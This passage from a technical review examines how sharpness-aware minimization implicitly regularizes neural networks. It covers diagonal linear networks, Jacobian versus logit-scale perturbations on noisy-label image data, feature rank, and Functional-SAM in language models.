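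Their experiments agree with this. On sparse regression problems with Gaussian inputs, 1-SAM had clearly lower test loss than gradient descent, while batch SAM did about as well as gradient descent. Batch SAM remained much worse than 1-SAM even after they tuned ρ for each method.

Both exponents grow with the total squared error accumulated over training, so slower convergence produces a stronger bias. Because the exponents depend on this error, this version of SAM, unlike the usual one, has no further effect once the network fits every example. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, found the same dependence on convergence speed for ordinary SGD.

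### Features of unequal size

The comparison with smaller starting weights needs a qualification, because SAM reduces the scale more for larger features. When α is small, the implicit penalty Q from gradient flow charges each unit of |β_j| roughly log(1/α²). By direct calculation, 1-SAM adds

2ρ ∫ mean of (r_i x_ij)² dτ

to that charge. If all features have similar average squares, the addition is about the same for each, and the solution moves towards the least ℓ1 norm. If they do not, SAM also favours smaller features, as the weighted ℓ1 norm from the Jacobian penalty does.

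These two effects can conflict. In the earlier example with x = (3, 4), y = 5 and α = 0.1, gradient flow ends at about (0.32, 1.01). Integrating the SAM equations numerically with ρ = 0.01 gives about (0.36, 0.98). SAM has moved the solution towards the smaller feature and slightly raised its ℓ1 norm, from 1.33 to 1.34, whereas smaller starting weights would have lowered the norm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments do not show this conflict because their Gaussian inputs have the same variance in every direction.

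### Random perturbations give a fixed penalty

SAM's bias varies over training because its perturbation follows the gradient. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied a variant that instead adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight before computing the gradient. Let ν² be the variance of the noise. For one example in a two-layer diagonal network, the average squared error is

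(y − f)² + ν²J² + ν⁴||x||².

The last term does not depend on the weights, so on average this method is exactly gradient descent with a fixed-strength penalty on J². Clara and colleagues assume whitened inputs, so the mean of J² is ||u||² + ||v||² and the penalty is ordinary weight decay. They also assume that some linear function fits the targets exactly.

At the minimum, the two layers have equal squared weights for every feature, and a true coefficient of size |b| becomes

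max(|b| − ν², 0).

With ν² = 0.5, for example, true coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.25 become 3.5, 0.5 and 0. Under gradient flow on the averaged loss, u_j² − v_j² decays at the constant relative rate 4ν², however well the network fits. In deeper diagonal networks, the average penalty also includes products of weights from several layers, so it is not just weight decay.

This result does not explain the benefits of ordinary SAM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random perturbations improved image classifiers only marginally.

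### Classification: a threshold in the starting weights

For the logistic loss, Moon and colleagues studied the worst-case perturbation without assuming that ρ is small. Most of their analysis uses a single training example x with label +1 and positive features of different sizes. Both layers start with the same positive weights, so they stay equal. This gives β_j = w_j², where w_j is the shared weight.

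They first allow the perturbation to change every weight by up to ρ, instead of limiting its total length. The worst case then lowers every positive weight by exactly ρ. Dividing out the slope of the loss, which affects only the speed, leaves

dw_j/dτ = x_j(w_j − ρ),

with the solution

w_j(τ) = ρ + (w_j(0) − ρ) exp(x_j τ).

Under gradient descent, every positive weight grows at a rate proportional to its size. SAM subtracts the constant ρx_j from this rate, so a weight that starts above ρ still grows exponentially, but one that starts below ρ shrinks. The shrinking weight reaches zero at time (1/x_j) log(ρ/(ρ − w_j(0))) and stays there, because the update pushes a slightly negative weight back up.

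Among the features that start above the threshold, the largest eventually dominates. If none does, the network unlearns everything and outputs zero.

Take x = (1, 2), ρ = 1 and starting weights (1.5, 0.5), so that β starts at (2.25, 0.25). SAM gives

w₁ = 1 + 0.5e^τ and w₂ = 1 − 0.5e^(2τ).

The weight on the stronger feature reaches zero at τ = 0.35 while the weaker feature's weight keeps growing, so the direction of β converges to (1, 0). Under gradient flow, β₁ = 2.25e^(2τ) and β₂ = 0.25e^(4τ), so the direction converges to (0, 1) instead.

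That limit exaggerates the practical difference. Under gradient flow, β₂ overtakes β₁ only when both reach 20.25, where the margin is about 61 and the loss is about 10⁻²⁶, far lower than a real training run would reach. At a margin of 10, where the loss is about 0.00005, gradient flow has β = (6.2, 1.9) and SAM has β = (10, 0). Gradient flow still has a larger coefficient on the weaker feature, but it also uses the stronger one, whose coefficient is zero under SAM.

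The outcome depends even more on the starting weights in deeper diagonal networks. With L ≥ 3 layers, SAM favours the feature above the threshold with the largest x_j(w_j(0) − ρ)^(L−2). For example, with three layers, x = (1, 2) and starting weights (3.5, 2), gradient descent favours the stronger feature because 2 × 2 exceeds 1 × 3.5, while SAM with ρ = 1 favours the weaker one because 1 × 2.5 exceeds 2 × 1.

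Moon and colleagues also trained two-layer and deeper diagonal networks on 100 points from two Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The paths followed the same patterns as with one example, both for finite steps and in continuous time.

### The usual perturbation: weaker features first

Standard SAM limits the total length of the perturbation to ρ. On one example, the path then climbs the margin minus ρJ, as in any two-layer linear network. For the diagonal network with equal layers, this gives

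dw_j/dτ = x_j w_j (1 − ρx_j/J), with J = sqrt(2 Σ x_k² w_k²).

Each coefficient β_j therefore grows at the relative rate

2x_j(1 − ρx_j/J).

Under gradient descent the growth rate is 2x_j, so the largest feature always grows fastest. Under SAM the rate is highest for features close to J/(2ρ) in size and negative for those larger than J/ρ. While the weights are small, J is small, so weaker features grow fastest. As J increases during training, stronger and stronger features grow fastest. Moon and colleagues call this sequential feature amplification.

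This happens because the perturbation is divided by the gradient's length. Without that division, the perturbation would change each weight in proportion to s x_j w_j, and the factor in brackets would be 1 − ρ s x_j. Since s is at most 1, a small ρ would have little effect, however small the weights were. Dividing by the gradient's length sJ cancels s and leaves J in the denominator, so the perturbation has length ρ even when the weights are tiny.

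In this example, x = (1, 2) and ρ = 1 again, but both features start at weight 0.6, so J starts at 1.90. The weaker feature grows faster until J reaches 3, and the stronger one shrinks until J reaches 2. The table compares the two paths, computed by numerical integration, at equal margins.

| Margin | Loss | β, gradient flow | β, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (start) | 0.29 | (0.36, 0.36) | (0.36, 0.36) |
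| 3 | 0.049 | (0.65, 1.17) | (1.97, 0.51) |
| 10 | 0.00005 | (1.25, 4.37) | (5.9, 2.0) |

At its peak, the weaker feature's coefficient is about 3.9 times the stronger one's. The stronger feature overtakes it only when the margin exceeds 70.

Moon and colleagues describe three ranges for the common starting weight α. If α is too small, every coefficient eventually shrinks, and the network never fits the example. In the middle range, J eventually grows and the fastest-growing feature changes from weaker to stronger. Above

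ρ(x_(d−1) + x_d)/(√2 ||x||),

where x_d and x_(d−1) are the two largest features, the largest grows fastest from the start. For x = (1, 2) this upper limit is 0.95ρ.

Near the lower end of the middle range, J falls before it rises. In a simulation with features 1 to 12, the coefficient on feature 4 grew fastest at first. The fastest growth then moved down to feature 1 before moving up to feature 12. Moon and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how far a weaker feature's coefficient can exceed that of the strongest. This bound often exceeds 10 when the features differ widely in size and α is near the bottom of the middle range. For the example in the table, the bound is only about 1.6, while the actual value is 3.9.

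These limits are proportional to ρ. With x = (1, 2) and ρ = 0.01, the starting weights must be below about 0.0095 for the weaker feature to grow faster. With many features of similar size, the upper limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The effect therefore matters most for networks that start with a small Jacobian norm relative to ρ times the size of their strongest features.

### The limit and the path

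Moon and colleagues also state a theorem about standard SAM on almost every separable dataset. If the layers start equal, the loss goes to zero, and the direction of β converges, then the limit is the ℓ1 max-margin direction, which has the largest margin for a given ℓ1 norm. Gradient descent converges to the same direction. When the dataset has only one example, this is the direction of that example's largest feature.

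The proof for several examples has a gap because it treats the slope of each example's loss at the perturbed weights as asymptotically equal to the slope at the original weights. This holds only if the perturbation's effect on the margin vanishes, but in a two-layer network that effect grows in proportion to the weights. The conclusion is still plausible, because the margin grows with the square of the weights, so the perturbation's effect becomes small by comparison. For a single example, a separate argument proves the same limit if α is large enough, and it covers the starting weight of 0.6 used in the table.

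### Checks on more realistic data

In simulations with one example and several sets of features, finite SAM steps produced the same sequence as the continuous-time equations. The main difference was that, from very small starting weights, the network often hovered near zero under finite steps instead of collapsing to it exactly. The sequence also appeared on Gaussian clusters with many examples and in deeper diagonal networks. Gradient descent favoured the strongest feature throughout.

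In the middle range of starting weights, the training loss under SAM first stayed on a plateau and then fell quickly once the stronger features began to grow. (The caption for these curves gives α = 0.35, ρ = 0.1 and features 1 to 6. By the paper's own formula, these settings belong to the range where the largest feature leads from the start, so ρ was probably larger.)

In a test on real images, Moon and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a network's prediction. With gradient descent, the highlighted regions were mainly the digit's strokes, while SAM put relatively more emphasis on faint and background pixels. This matches the theory only qualitatively, since a dim pixel in a convolutional network is not the same as a small coordinate in a diagonal one. Relying more on weak features is also not always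 an advantage, because some of them may be noise.

### A fixed penalty gives the opposite order

With a single example, J-SAM and 1-SAM follow the same path, so sequential feature amplification comes entirely from the Jacobian term. But replacing that term with a penalty of fixed strength gives the wrong prediction.

Suppose we add (κ/2)J² to the logistic loss on one example. By direct calculation, w_j then grows at the relative rate

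x_j(s − κx_j).

Features of size close to s/(2κ) grow fastest. As the network fits the example, s falls, so the advantage moves from stronger features to weaker ones. With x = (1, 2) and κ = 0.05, the stronger feature grows faster until s falls to 0.15, and it starts to shrink when s falls below 0.1. Training ends at about β = (2.9, 0), with only the weaker feature left.

SAM replaces κ with ρs/J. The factor s then multiplies both the growth and the shrinkage, so it no longer affects which feature grows fastest. That now depends on J, which rises as the network learns. From equal starting weights of 0.6, a network trained using SAM with ρ = 1 relies first on the weaker feature and, in the limit, on the stronger one. With the fixed penalty, it ends up relying on the weaker feature alone.

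## Tests in nonlinear networks

The derivation for two-layer linear networks suggests two experiments on nonlinear ones. The first applies SAM's perturbation to a single factor of each example's gradient to see which factor produces the benefit. The second drops the perturbation and instead adds penalties on the activations and last-layer weights to the loss. Baek and colleagues ran both on image classifiers trained on data with wrong labels.

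### Perturbing only the Jacobian or only the logit scale

They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the training labels to a random different class. Each run made 200 passes through the data, with batches of 128, a constant step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005. They did not augment the images with crops or flips. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the batch. Batch normalisation makes 1-SAM unstable because 1-SAM passes each example through the network separately, so they instead used layer normalisation, which rescales each example's activations on its own.

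Baek and colleagues tuned the step size for SGD, then tuned ρ for 1-SAM at that step size and chose ρ = 0.01. They used the same ρ for L-SAM and J-SAM. The table lists the best test accuracy reached at any point in training.

| Method | Best test accuracy | Gain over SGD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% | – |
| L-SAM | 54.13% | 1.65 |
| SGD with explicit penalties | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| J-SAM | 69.17% | 16.69 |
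| 1-SAM | 69.47% | 16.99 |

J-SAM keeps 98% of the gain from 1-SAM, and L-SAM keeps about 10%. The reweighting from the one-layer model also occurs in this network, since the perturbation raised the logit scale by a larger factor on correctly labelled examples than on mislabelled ones. However, it made little difference to accuracy at this ρ.

L-SAM might do better with a larger ρ, since the table uses the value that worked best for 1-SAM. In the one-layer experiments, where SAM can change only the logit scale, accuracy kept rising with ρ. The table also gives a single figure for each method and no measure of variation between runs, although chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between L-SAM and J-SAM.

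A bigger concern is that the result may depend heavily on the training recipe, because 52% is a low baseline. Luong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 25% wrong labels, using augmentation, momentum and a step size that fell during training. Their best test accuracy with SAM was 93.05%. They also found a much smaller advantage for SAM over SGD. For a ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SAM raised accuracy from 69.1% to 71.1% with 25% wrong labels and from 59.7% to 62.5% with 50%. They used batch SAM, so the smaller gains could reflect the shared perturbation, the better recipe or both. Either way, a 17-point gain is not typical of SAM when some labels are wrong.

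### Explicit penalties recover half the gain

For the second experiment, Baek and colleagues trained with ordinary SGD on the objective

L(θ) + γ_z × mean of ||z|| + γ_v ||v||²,

where z is now the last hidden activation of the ResNet, v its last-layer weights, and γ_z and γ_v are fixed strengths. This raised the best accuracy to 60.8%, which is 49% of the gain from 1-SAM. The abstract's statement that such alternatives "largely recover the benefits" is too strong. The main text is more accurate, describing a gap that narrows from 17 points to 9.

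With correct labels, the penalties helped much less. Even with tuned strengths, they raised accuracy by about 1 point, compared with 8 points for SAM, and accuracy with the penalties declined later in training. Most of SAM's benefit on correctly labelled data must therefore come from something other than these two penalties.

Even with wrong labels, the explicit penalties recover only half the gain, and the linear analysis suggests several possible reasons. The strength of J-SAM's shrinkage varies across examples and during training, while γ_z and γ_v are constant. In a three-layer linear network, the Jacobian norm contains the activations of both hidden layers, but the explicit penalty covers only the last one. With several classes, J-SAM shrinks the last layer only along each example's error, not in every direction. The experiment changes all of these at once, so we can't tell which of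 them matters. It also reports the two penalties only in combination. I suspect the activation penalty accounts for more of the gain, since every run already included weight decay on v, but the published numbers aren't enough to check this.

### Norms, smaller networks and more data

Baek and colleagues also measured the norms of the last hidden activation and the last-layer weights, which should both shrink according to the derivation. Both fell significantly when they trained the ResNet18 with SAM. This fits the linear result but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because they measured full 1-SAM and because a network that memorises fewer wrong labels may need smaller outputs anyway.

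In a closer test of Proposition 4.1, Baek and colleagues trained a linear network and a ReLU network, each with two layers, 500 hidden units and no bias terms, on flattened CIFAR-10 images with 30% wrong labels. In both, J-SAM again kept nearly all of SAM's benefit, and the reweighting by the logit scale was again visible. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image, so a linear network cannot set its training outputs independently. Penalising those outputs can therefore change the learned function.

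The gap between 1-SAM and SGD on the ResNet18 grew as the training set increased from 10% to 50% to 100% of the data. Both methods improved with wider networks and larger step sizes, but SGD with a large step size still performed worse than SAM. At a step size of 0.001, SAM needed at least twice as many passes to clearly outperform SGD.

SAM also had higher test accuracy than SGD on Tiny-ImageNet with 30% wrong labels and on Flowers102, a small dataset of flower photographs, with 20% wrong labels. On the mislabelled training images, it predicted the true class more often. On Flowers102, test accuracy did not fall for either method when the network began to overfit, so test accuracy often, but not always, peaks in the middle of training.

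### Competing explanations for robustness to wrong labels

According to Baek and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion earlier analysed SAM in linear models with wrong labels and attributed the robustness of neural networks to the logit scale. L-SAM's poor result is evidence against that explanation, at least at ρ = 0.01.

Luong and colleagues propose another explanation, based on individual entries of the gradient. Their theory covers 1-SAM in a one-layer model. They consider two inputs of equal length from the same class, one of them mislabelled, that share the value of some feature, and they assume the model already predicts the true class for both. The two examples' gradient entries for the shared feature's weight then have opposite signs, and the mislabelled example's entry is larger in magnitude. They prove that the sum of the two entries is smaller in magnitude under 1-SAM than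 under SGD but keeps the same sign.

For example, suppose the margins are 1 and −1 and ρ||x|| = 1. Under SGD the logit scales are 0.269 and 0.731, so the net pull towards the wrong label is 0.462. Under 1-SAM they are 0.500 and 0.881, so the net pull is 0.381, which is 18% smaller. The Jacobian is fixed in this model, so the reduction comes entirely from the logit-scale reweighting.

Luong and colleagues divided each entry of the SAM gradient in deep networks by the corresponding entry of the SGD gradient, and called an entry down-weighted if this ratio was between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels, 35–45% of entries were down-weighted throughout training in each of three architectures.

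They then restricted the SGD gradient to the down-weighted entries and compared its direction with that of the gradient from the mislabelled examples alone. The cosine similarity peaked at about 0.7, so the down-weighted entries must hold at least 49% of the squared length of the mislabelled examples' gradient. That is only slightly more than their share of the entries, and there is no comparable figure for the remaining entries.

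Luong and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they trained with SAM's gradient but restored the SGD value in every down-weighted entry. By the end of training, this version fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for SAM, while its accuracy on correctly labelled examples was similar.

This ablation does not separate the effects of the logit scale and the Jacobian, because each entry of the SAM gradient contains both perturbations. The logit scale causes down-weighting in the two-example case above, but only the Jacobian can cause it on a single example, because L-SAM scales up every entry by the same factor. In the earlier example with t = +1, J-SAM reduced the first entry of the update for v from 0.119 to 0.095. Repeating the measurement with L-SAM and J-SAM in place of SAM would show how much each perturbation contributes.

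Larger updates could also explain the 80% more simply, by speeding up memorisation by themselves. Where the SGD and SAM gradient entries have the same sign, the modified update takes the larger of the two, and where the signs differ, it keeps SAM's. A control that enlarged a random selection of entries would help to rule this explanation out.

Luong and colleagues also tested SANER, a method that halves the down-weighted entries of the SAM gradient. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18, SANER raised test accuracy from 69.7% to 72.9% with 25% wrong labels and from 61.2% to 66.3% with 50%. With correct labels it made almost no difference. Enlarging the same entries instead increased the fitting of wrong labels. These results make it plausible that the entries matter for memorisation, whatever causes SAM to shrink them.

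Baek and colleagues' ablation separates the two factors, but only within each step. J-SAM changes the weights, and the new weights determine the logit scales at later steps. Their hypothesis of implicit up-weighting relies on this later effect. Both sides think that SAM helps correctly labelled examples keep their influence on the gradient, so they disagree only about whether it does so directly or by keeping the outputs small.

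### Activations and feature rank in ReLU networks

The activation penalty has a close counterpart in two-layer ReLU networks. Let u_j = w_j·x be the input to hidden unit j, whose activation is max(0, u_j), and let r be the residual under the squared loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, to first order in ρ, every SAM step on one example contains a component that lowers u_j by

ηρ (|r|/J) ||x||² max(0, u_j).

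This is J-SAM's activation term with |r| in place of s. The Jacobian norm J has the same form as in the linear network, except that it includes only the last-layer weights of active units. By direct calculation, the matching term for the last layer also shrinks only those weights.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe this component as driving u_j to negative values, which would switch the unit off. The component reduces u_j by only a small fraction on the example that produces it, so it cannot switch the unit off there by itself, but it can on a different input. Suppose u_j is 1 on x and 0.01 on x′, and x·x′ is half of ||x||². Lowering u_j by 0.04 on x lowers it by 0.02 on x′, to −0.01, and the unit no longer responds to x′.

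In a small experiment, they trained a network with 100 hidden units to imitate one with three. They used SAM for the first half of training, then turned it off so that the network could converge. They measured how many independent directions the activations occupy by counting the principal components needed to explain nearly all of their variance, and called this count the feature rank. SAM reduced the feature rank from 19 to 4 and improved generalisation. At the largest ρ, only 10 of the 100 units were active on any training example.

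The weight norm rose with ρ in this experiment, whereas weight decay would have lowered it. So lower activations do not require smaller weights in a ReLU network, because a unit can also become inactive when its weight vector turns away from the data. The linear network can reach low rank without inactive units. When the average of J² is minimal for a given β, every training activation is a multiple of v, so the feature rank is one.

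The drop in rank also appears in much larger models. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared published image transformers trained on ImageNet with and without SAM. They measured rank as the number of components that explain 99% of the variance. SAM lowered the rank from 412 to 346 halfway through ViT-B/16, and from 387 to 250 in the larger ViT-L/16. The one exception was at a single depth of MLP-Mixer, a different architecture, where the rank rose from 301 to 477.

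Inactive units explain only part of the reduction in rank. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using SAM with ρ = 0.6, 77% of the units in the last block were active, compared with all of them under standard training. In a transformer trained to match images with captions, SAM lowered the rank without reducing the number of active units, and most of the drop in rank came from the attention layers.

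Low rank does not seem to explain why SAM improves accuracy, either. As ρ increased, the rank kept falling, while test error first improved and then got worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues forced the rank down directly in the image–caption model by inserting a narrow linear layer. Image retrieval error changed from 23.3% to 22.7%, and text retrieval error from 22.2% to 22.9%, whereas SAM reduced them by 4.7 and 3.0 points. They conclude that low rank is a useful side effect, for instance because it makes stored features easier to compress.

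Baek and colleagues later described their result on activations as closely connected to this one. Both papers report that SAM lowers activations, but they study different benefits, and neither tests whether low-rank features help a network resist wrong labels.

### Functional-SAM in language models

The Jacobian term can be tested in language models, where plain SAM does not work well. Singh and colleagues found that SAM usually gave a slightly higher validation loss than AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay), despite needing twice the computation per step.

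To find out why, they compared the two terms in the gradient of SAM's first-order penalty. The logit term comes from the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, and what they call the functional term corresponds to J-SAM's shrinkage.

The logit and functional terms' shares are their squared lengths divided by the squared length of their sum. A third share, for the overlap, brings the total to 1. In image transformers, the logit share started near zero and soon became comparable to the functional share. In transformers trained on C4, a large web-text dataset, the logit share was close to 1 after the first few steps and the functional share was much smaller. Because the two terms usually oppose each other, following the combined gradient could work against the functional term.

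In the linear network, too, the balance between the two terms depends on the scale of the weights and on how well the model fits.

Singh and colleagues regard the logit term as a spurious way to reduce sharpness, because greater confidence alone can lower the measured curvature. Their alternative, Functional-SAM, is J-SAM with one perturbation for the whole batch.

On a model with 2 million parameters, AdamW reached a loss of 3.90, SAM 3.91 and Functional-SAM 3.88. Preconditioning, which rescales the perturbation of each weight using the statistics that Adam already keeps, lowered the loss to 3.89 for SAM and 3.86 for Functional-SAM. These differences are small, but they are larger than the variation between random seeds, which was in about the fourth decimal place.

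For larger models, they tested only the preconditioned version of Functional-SAM. The table gives the losses after 10,000 steps.

| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.07 | 3.05 |

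At 1.2 billion parameters, the two versions of SAM that also perturb the logit scale were numerically unstable. Singh and colleagues obtained the results in the table for these versions by increasing ρ gradually at the start of training. In longer runs at this size, with data scaled to model size, Functional-SAM reached 2.61 and AdamW reached 2.63.

Lowering the loss from 3.08 to 3.05 reduces perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 3%. But the comparison uses the same number of steps for both optimisers, and a Functional-SAM step takes about twice as much compute as an AdamW step. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Functional-SAM would still do better if AdamW ran for twice as many steps, which matters more in practice.

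The same experiments give a reason not to judge a method by the flatness of its solution. The next table gives the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian for two model sizes, from the runs with scaled data.

| Method | Loss (24M) | Largest eigenvalue (24M) | Trace (24M) | Loss (118M) | Largest eigenvalue (118M) | Trace (118M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 | 3.120 | 9.3 | 3,299 |
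| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 | 3.126 | 3.4 | 2,236 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 | 3.108 | 7.4 | 2,920 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 | 3.096 | 8.9 | 2,791 |

At both sizes, plain SAM had the smallest top eigenvalue and the worst loss. Singh and colleagues correctly note that their methods have better losses and lower curvature than AdamW. But in the larger model, plain SAM also had the lowest trace, so neither the top eigenvalue nor the trace ranks the methods correctly by loss.

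These results are evidence that the Jacobian term matters, but they don't test the penalties on activations and last-layer weights, because Singh and colleagues did not train with them. Their shared perturbation should also produce weaker shrinkage than 1-SAM, because the contributions of different examples can cancel. The explanation for wrong labels can't apply directly either, since their models saw each batch of text only once and had little chance to memorise errors.

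### Estimating the penalty from the updates

A more direct test would measure the penalty that a training procedure implies in a deep network. The gradient matching of Rudoler and colleagues does this for any penalty that one can write down. If an update Δθ follows the gradient of L + R, then

−Δθ/η − ∇L = ∇R.

Every term on the left-hand side is measurable, so least squares can find the combination of candidate penalties whose gradients best fit that side. Each weight gives one equation, so a large network provides plenty of data to estimate a few penalty strengths. The version that uses only the final weights sets Δθ to zero.

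Rudoler and colleagues checked the method on cases with known answers. For early stopping in least squares with ten coefficients, theory predicts a quadratic penalty with 55 free parameters, and they recovered it from ten training runs on different targets. With one run they could fit only ten parameters, so they penalised each coefficient separately, with no interactions. The result differed from the theoretical penalty, but retraining with it gave the same weights. For finite steps, they compared gradient descent with an accurate approximation of gradient flow and recovered Barrett and Dherin's coefficient of η/4.

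Dropout was harder to describe as a penalty. They trained 480 ReLU networks on MNIST and fitted an L2 penalty on the weights at the end of each run. The penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient. They then retrained the networks of one architecture with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither.

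The linear theory suggests why this failed. Dropout in a two-layer linear network penalises the squared contributions v_j² z_j² of the hidden units, not the squared weights, so an L2 penalty is a poor approximation to it. The fitted penalty strengths were also tiny, around 10⁻⁹. All the networks in the retraining test classified every training example correctly, and near a good fit the loss gradient carries little information about a penalty that mattered earlier.

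That second problem would be worse for SAM with wrong labels, where accuracy peaks in the middle of training. Rudoler and colleagues do not apply their method to SAM. The version that uses individual updates would be the natural choice, but applying it naively would give the wrong answer, as the earlier worked example with t = +1 shows.

Fitting the two L2 penalties to the 1-SAM direction minus the SGD direction gives, by direct calculation, estimated strengths of −0.026 for the activations and −0.039 for the last-layer weights. The negative signs suggest that 1-SAM enlarges both, because the longer SGD step from the logit scale outweighs the shrinkage. Including the SGD direction as a third candidate makes the fit exact, with a strength of 0.025 for both penalties and an SGD step that is 106% longer. Fitting J-SAM instead of 1-SAM avoids the problem and gives 0.012 for both.

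With many examples the fit would no longer be exact, because the strength of the penalties differs from one example to the next. But estimates at successive points in training would show how the average strength changes, and the quality of the fit would show how much of J-SAM's effect the two penalties capture. Adding penalties on the activations of earlier layers to the fit would test one possible reason why Baek and colleagues' fixed penalties recovered only half the gain.
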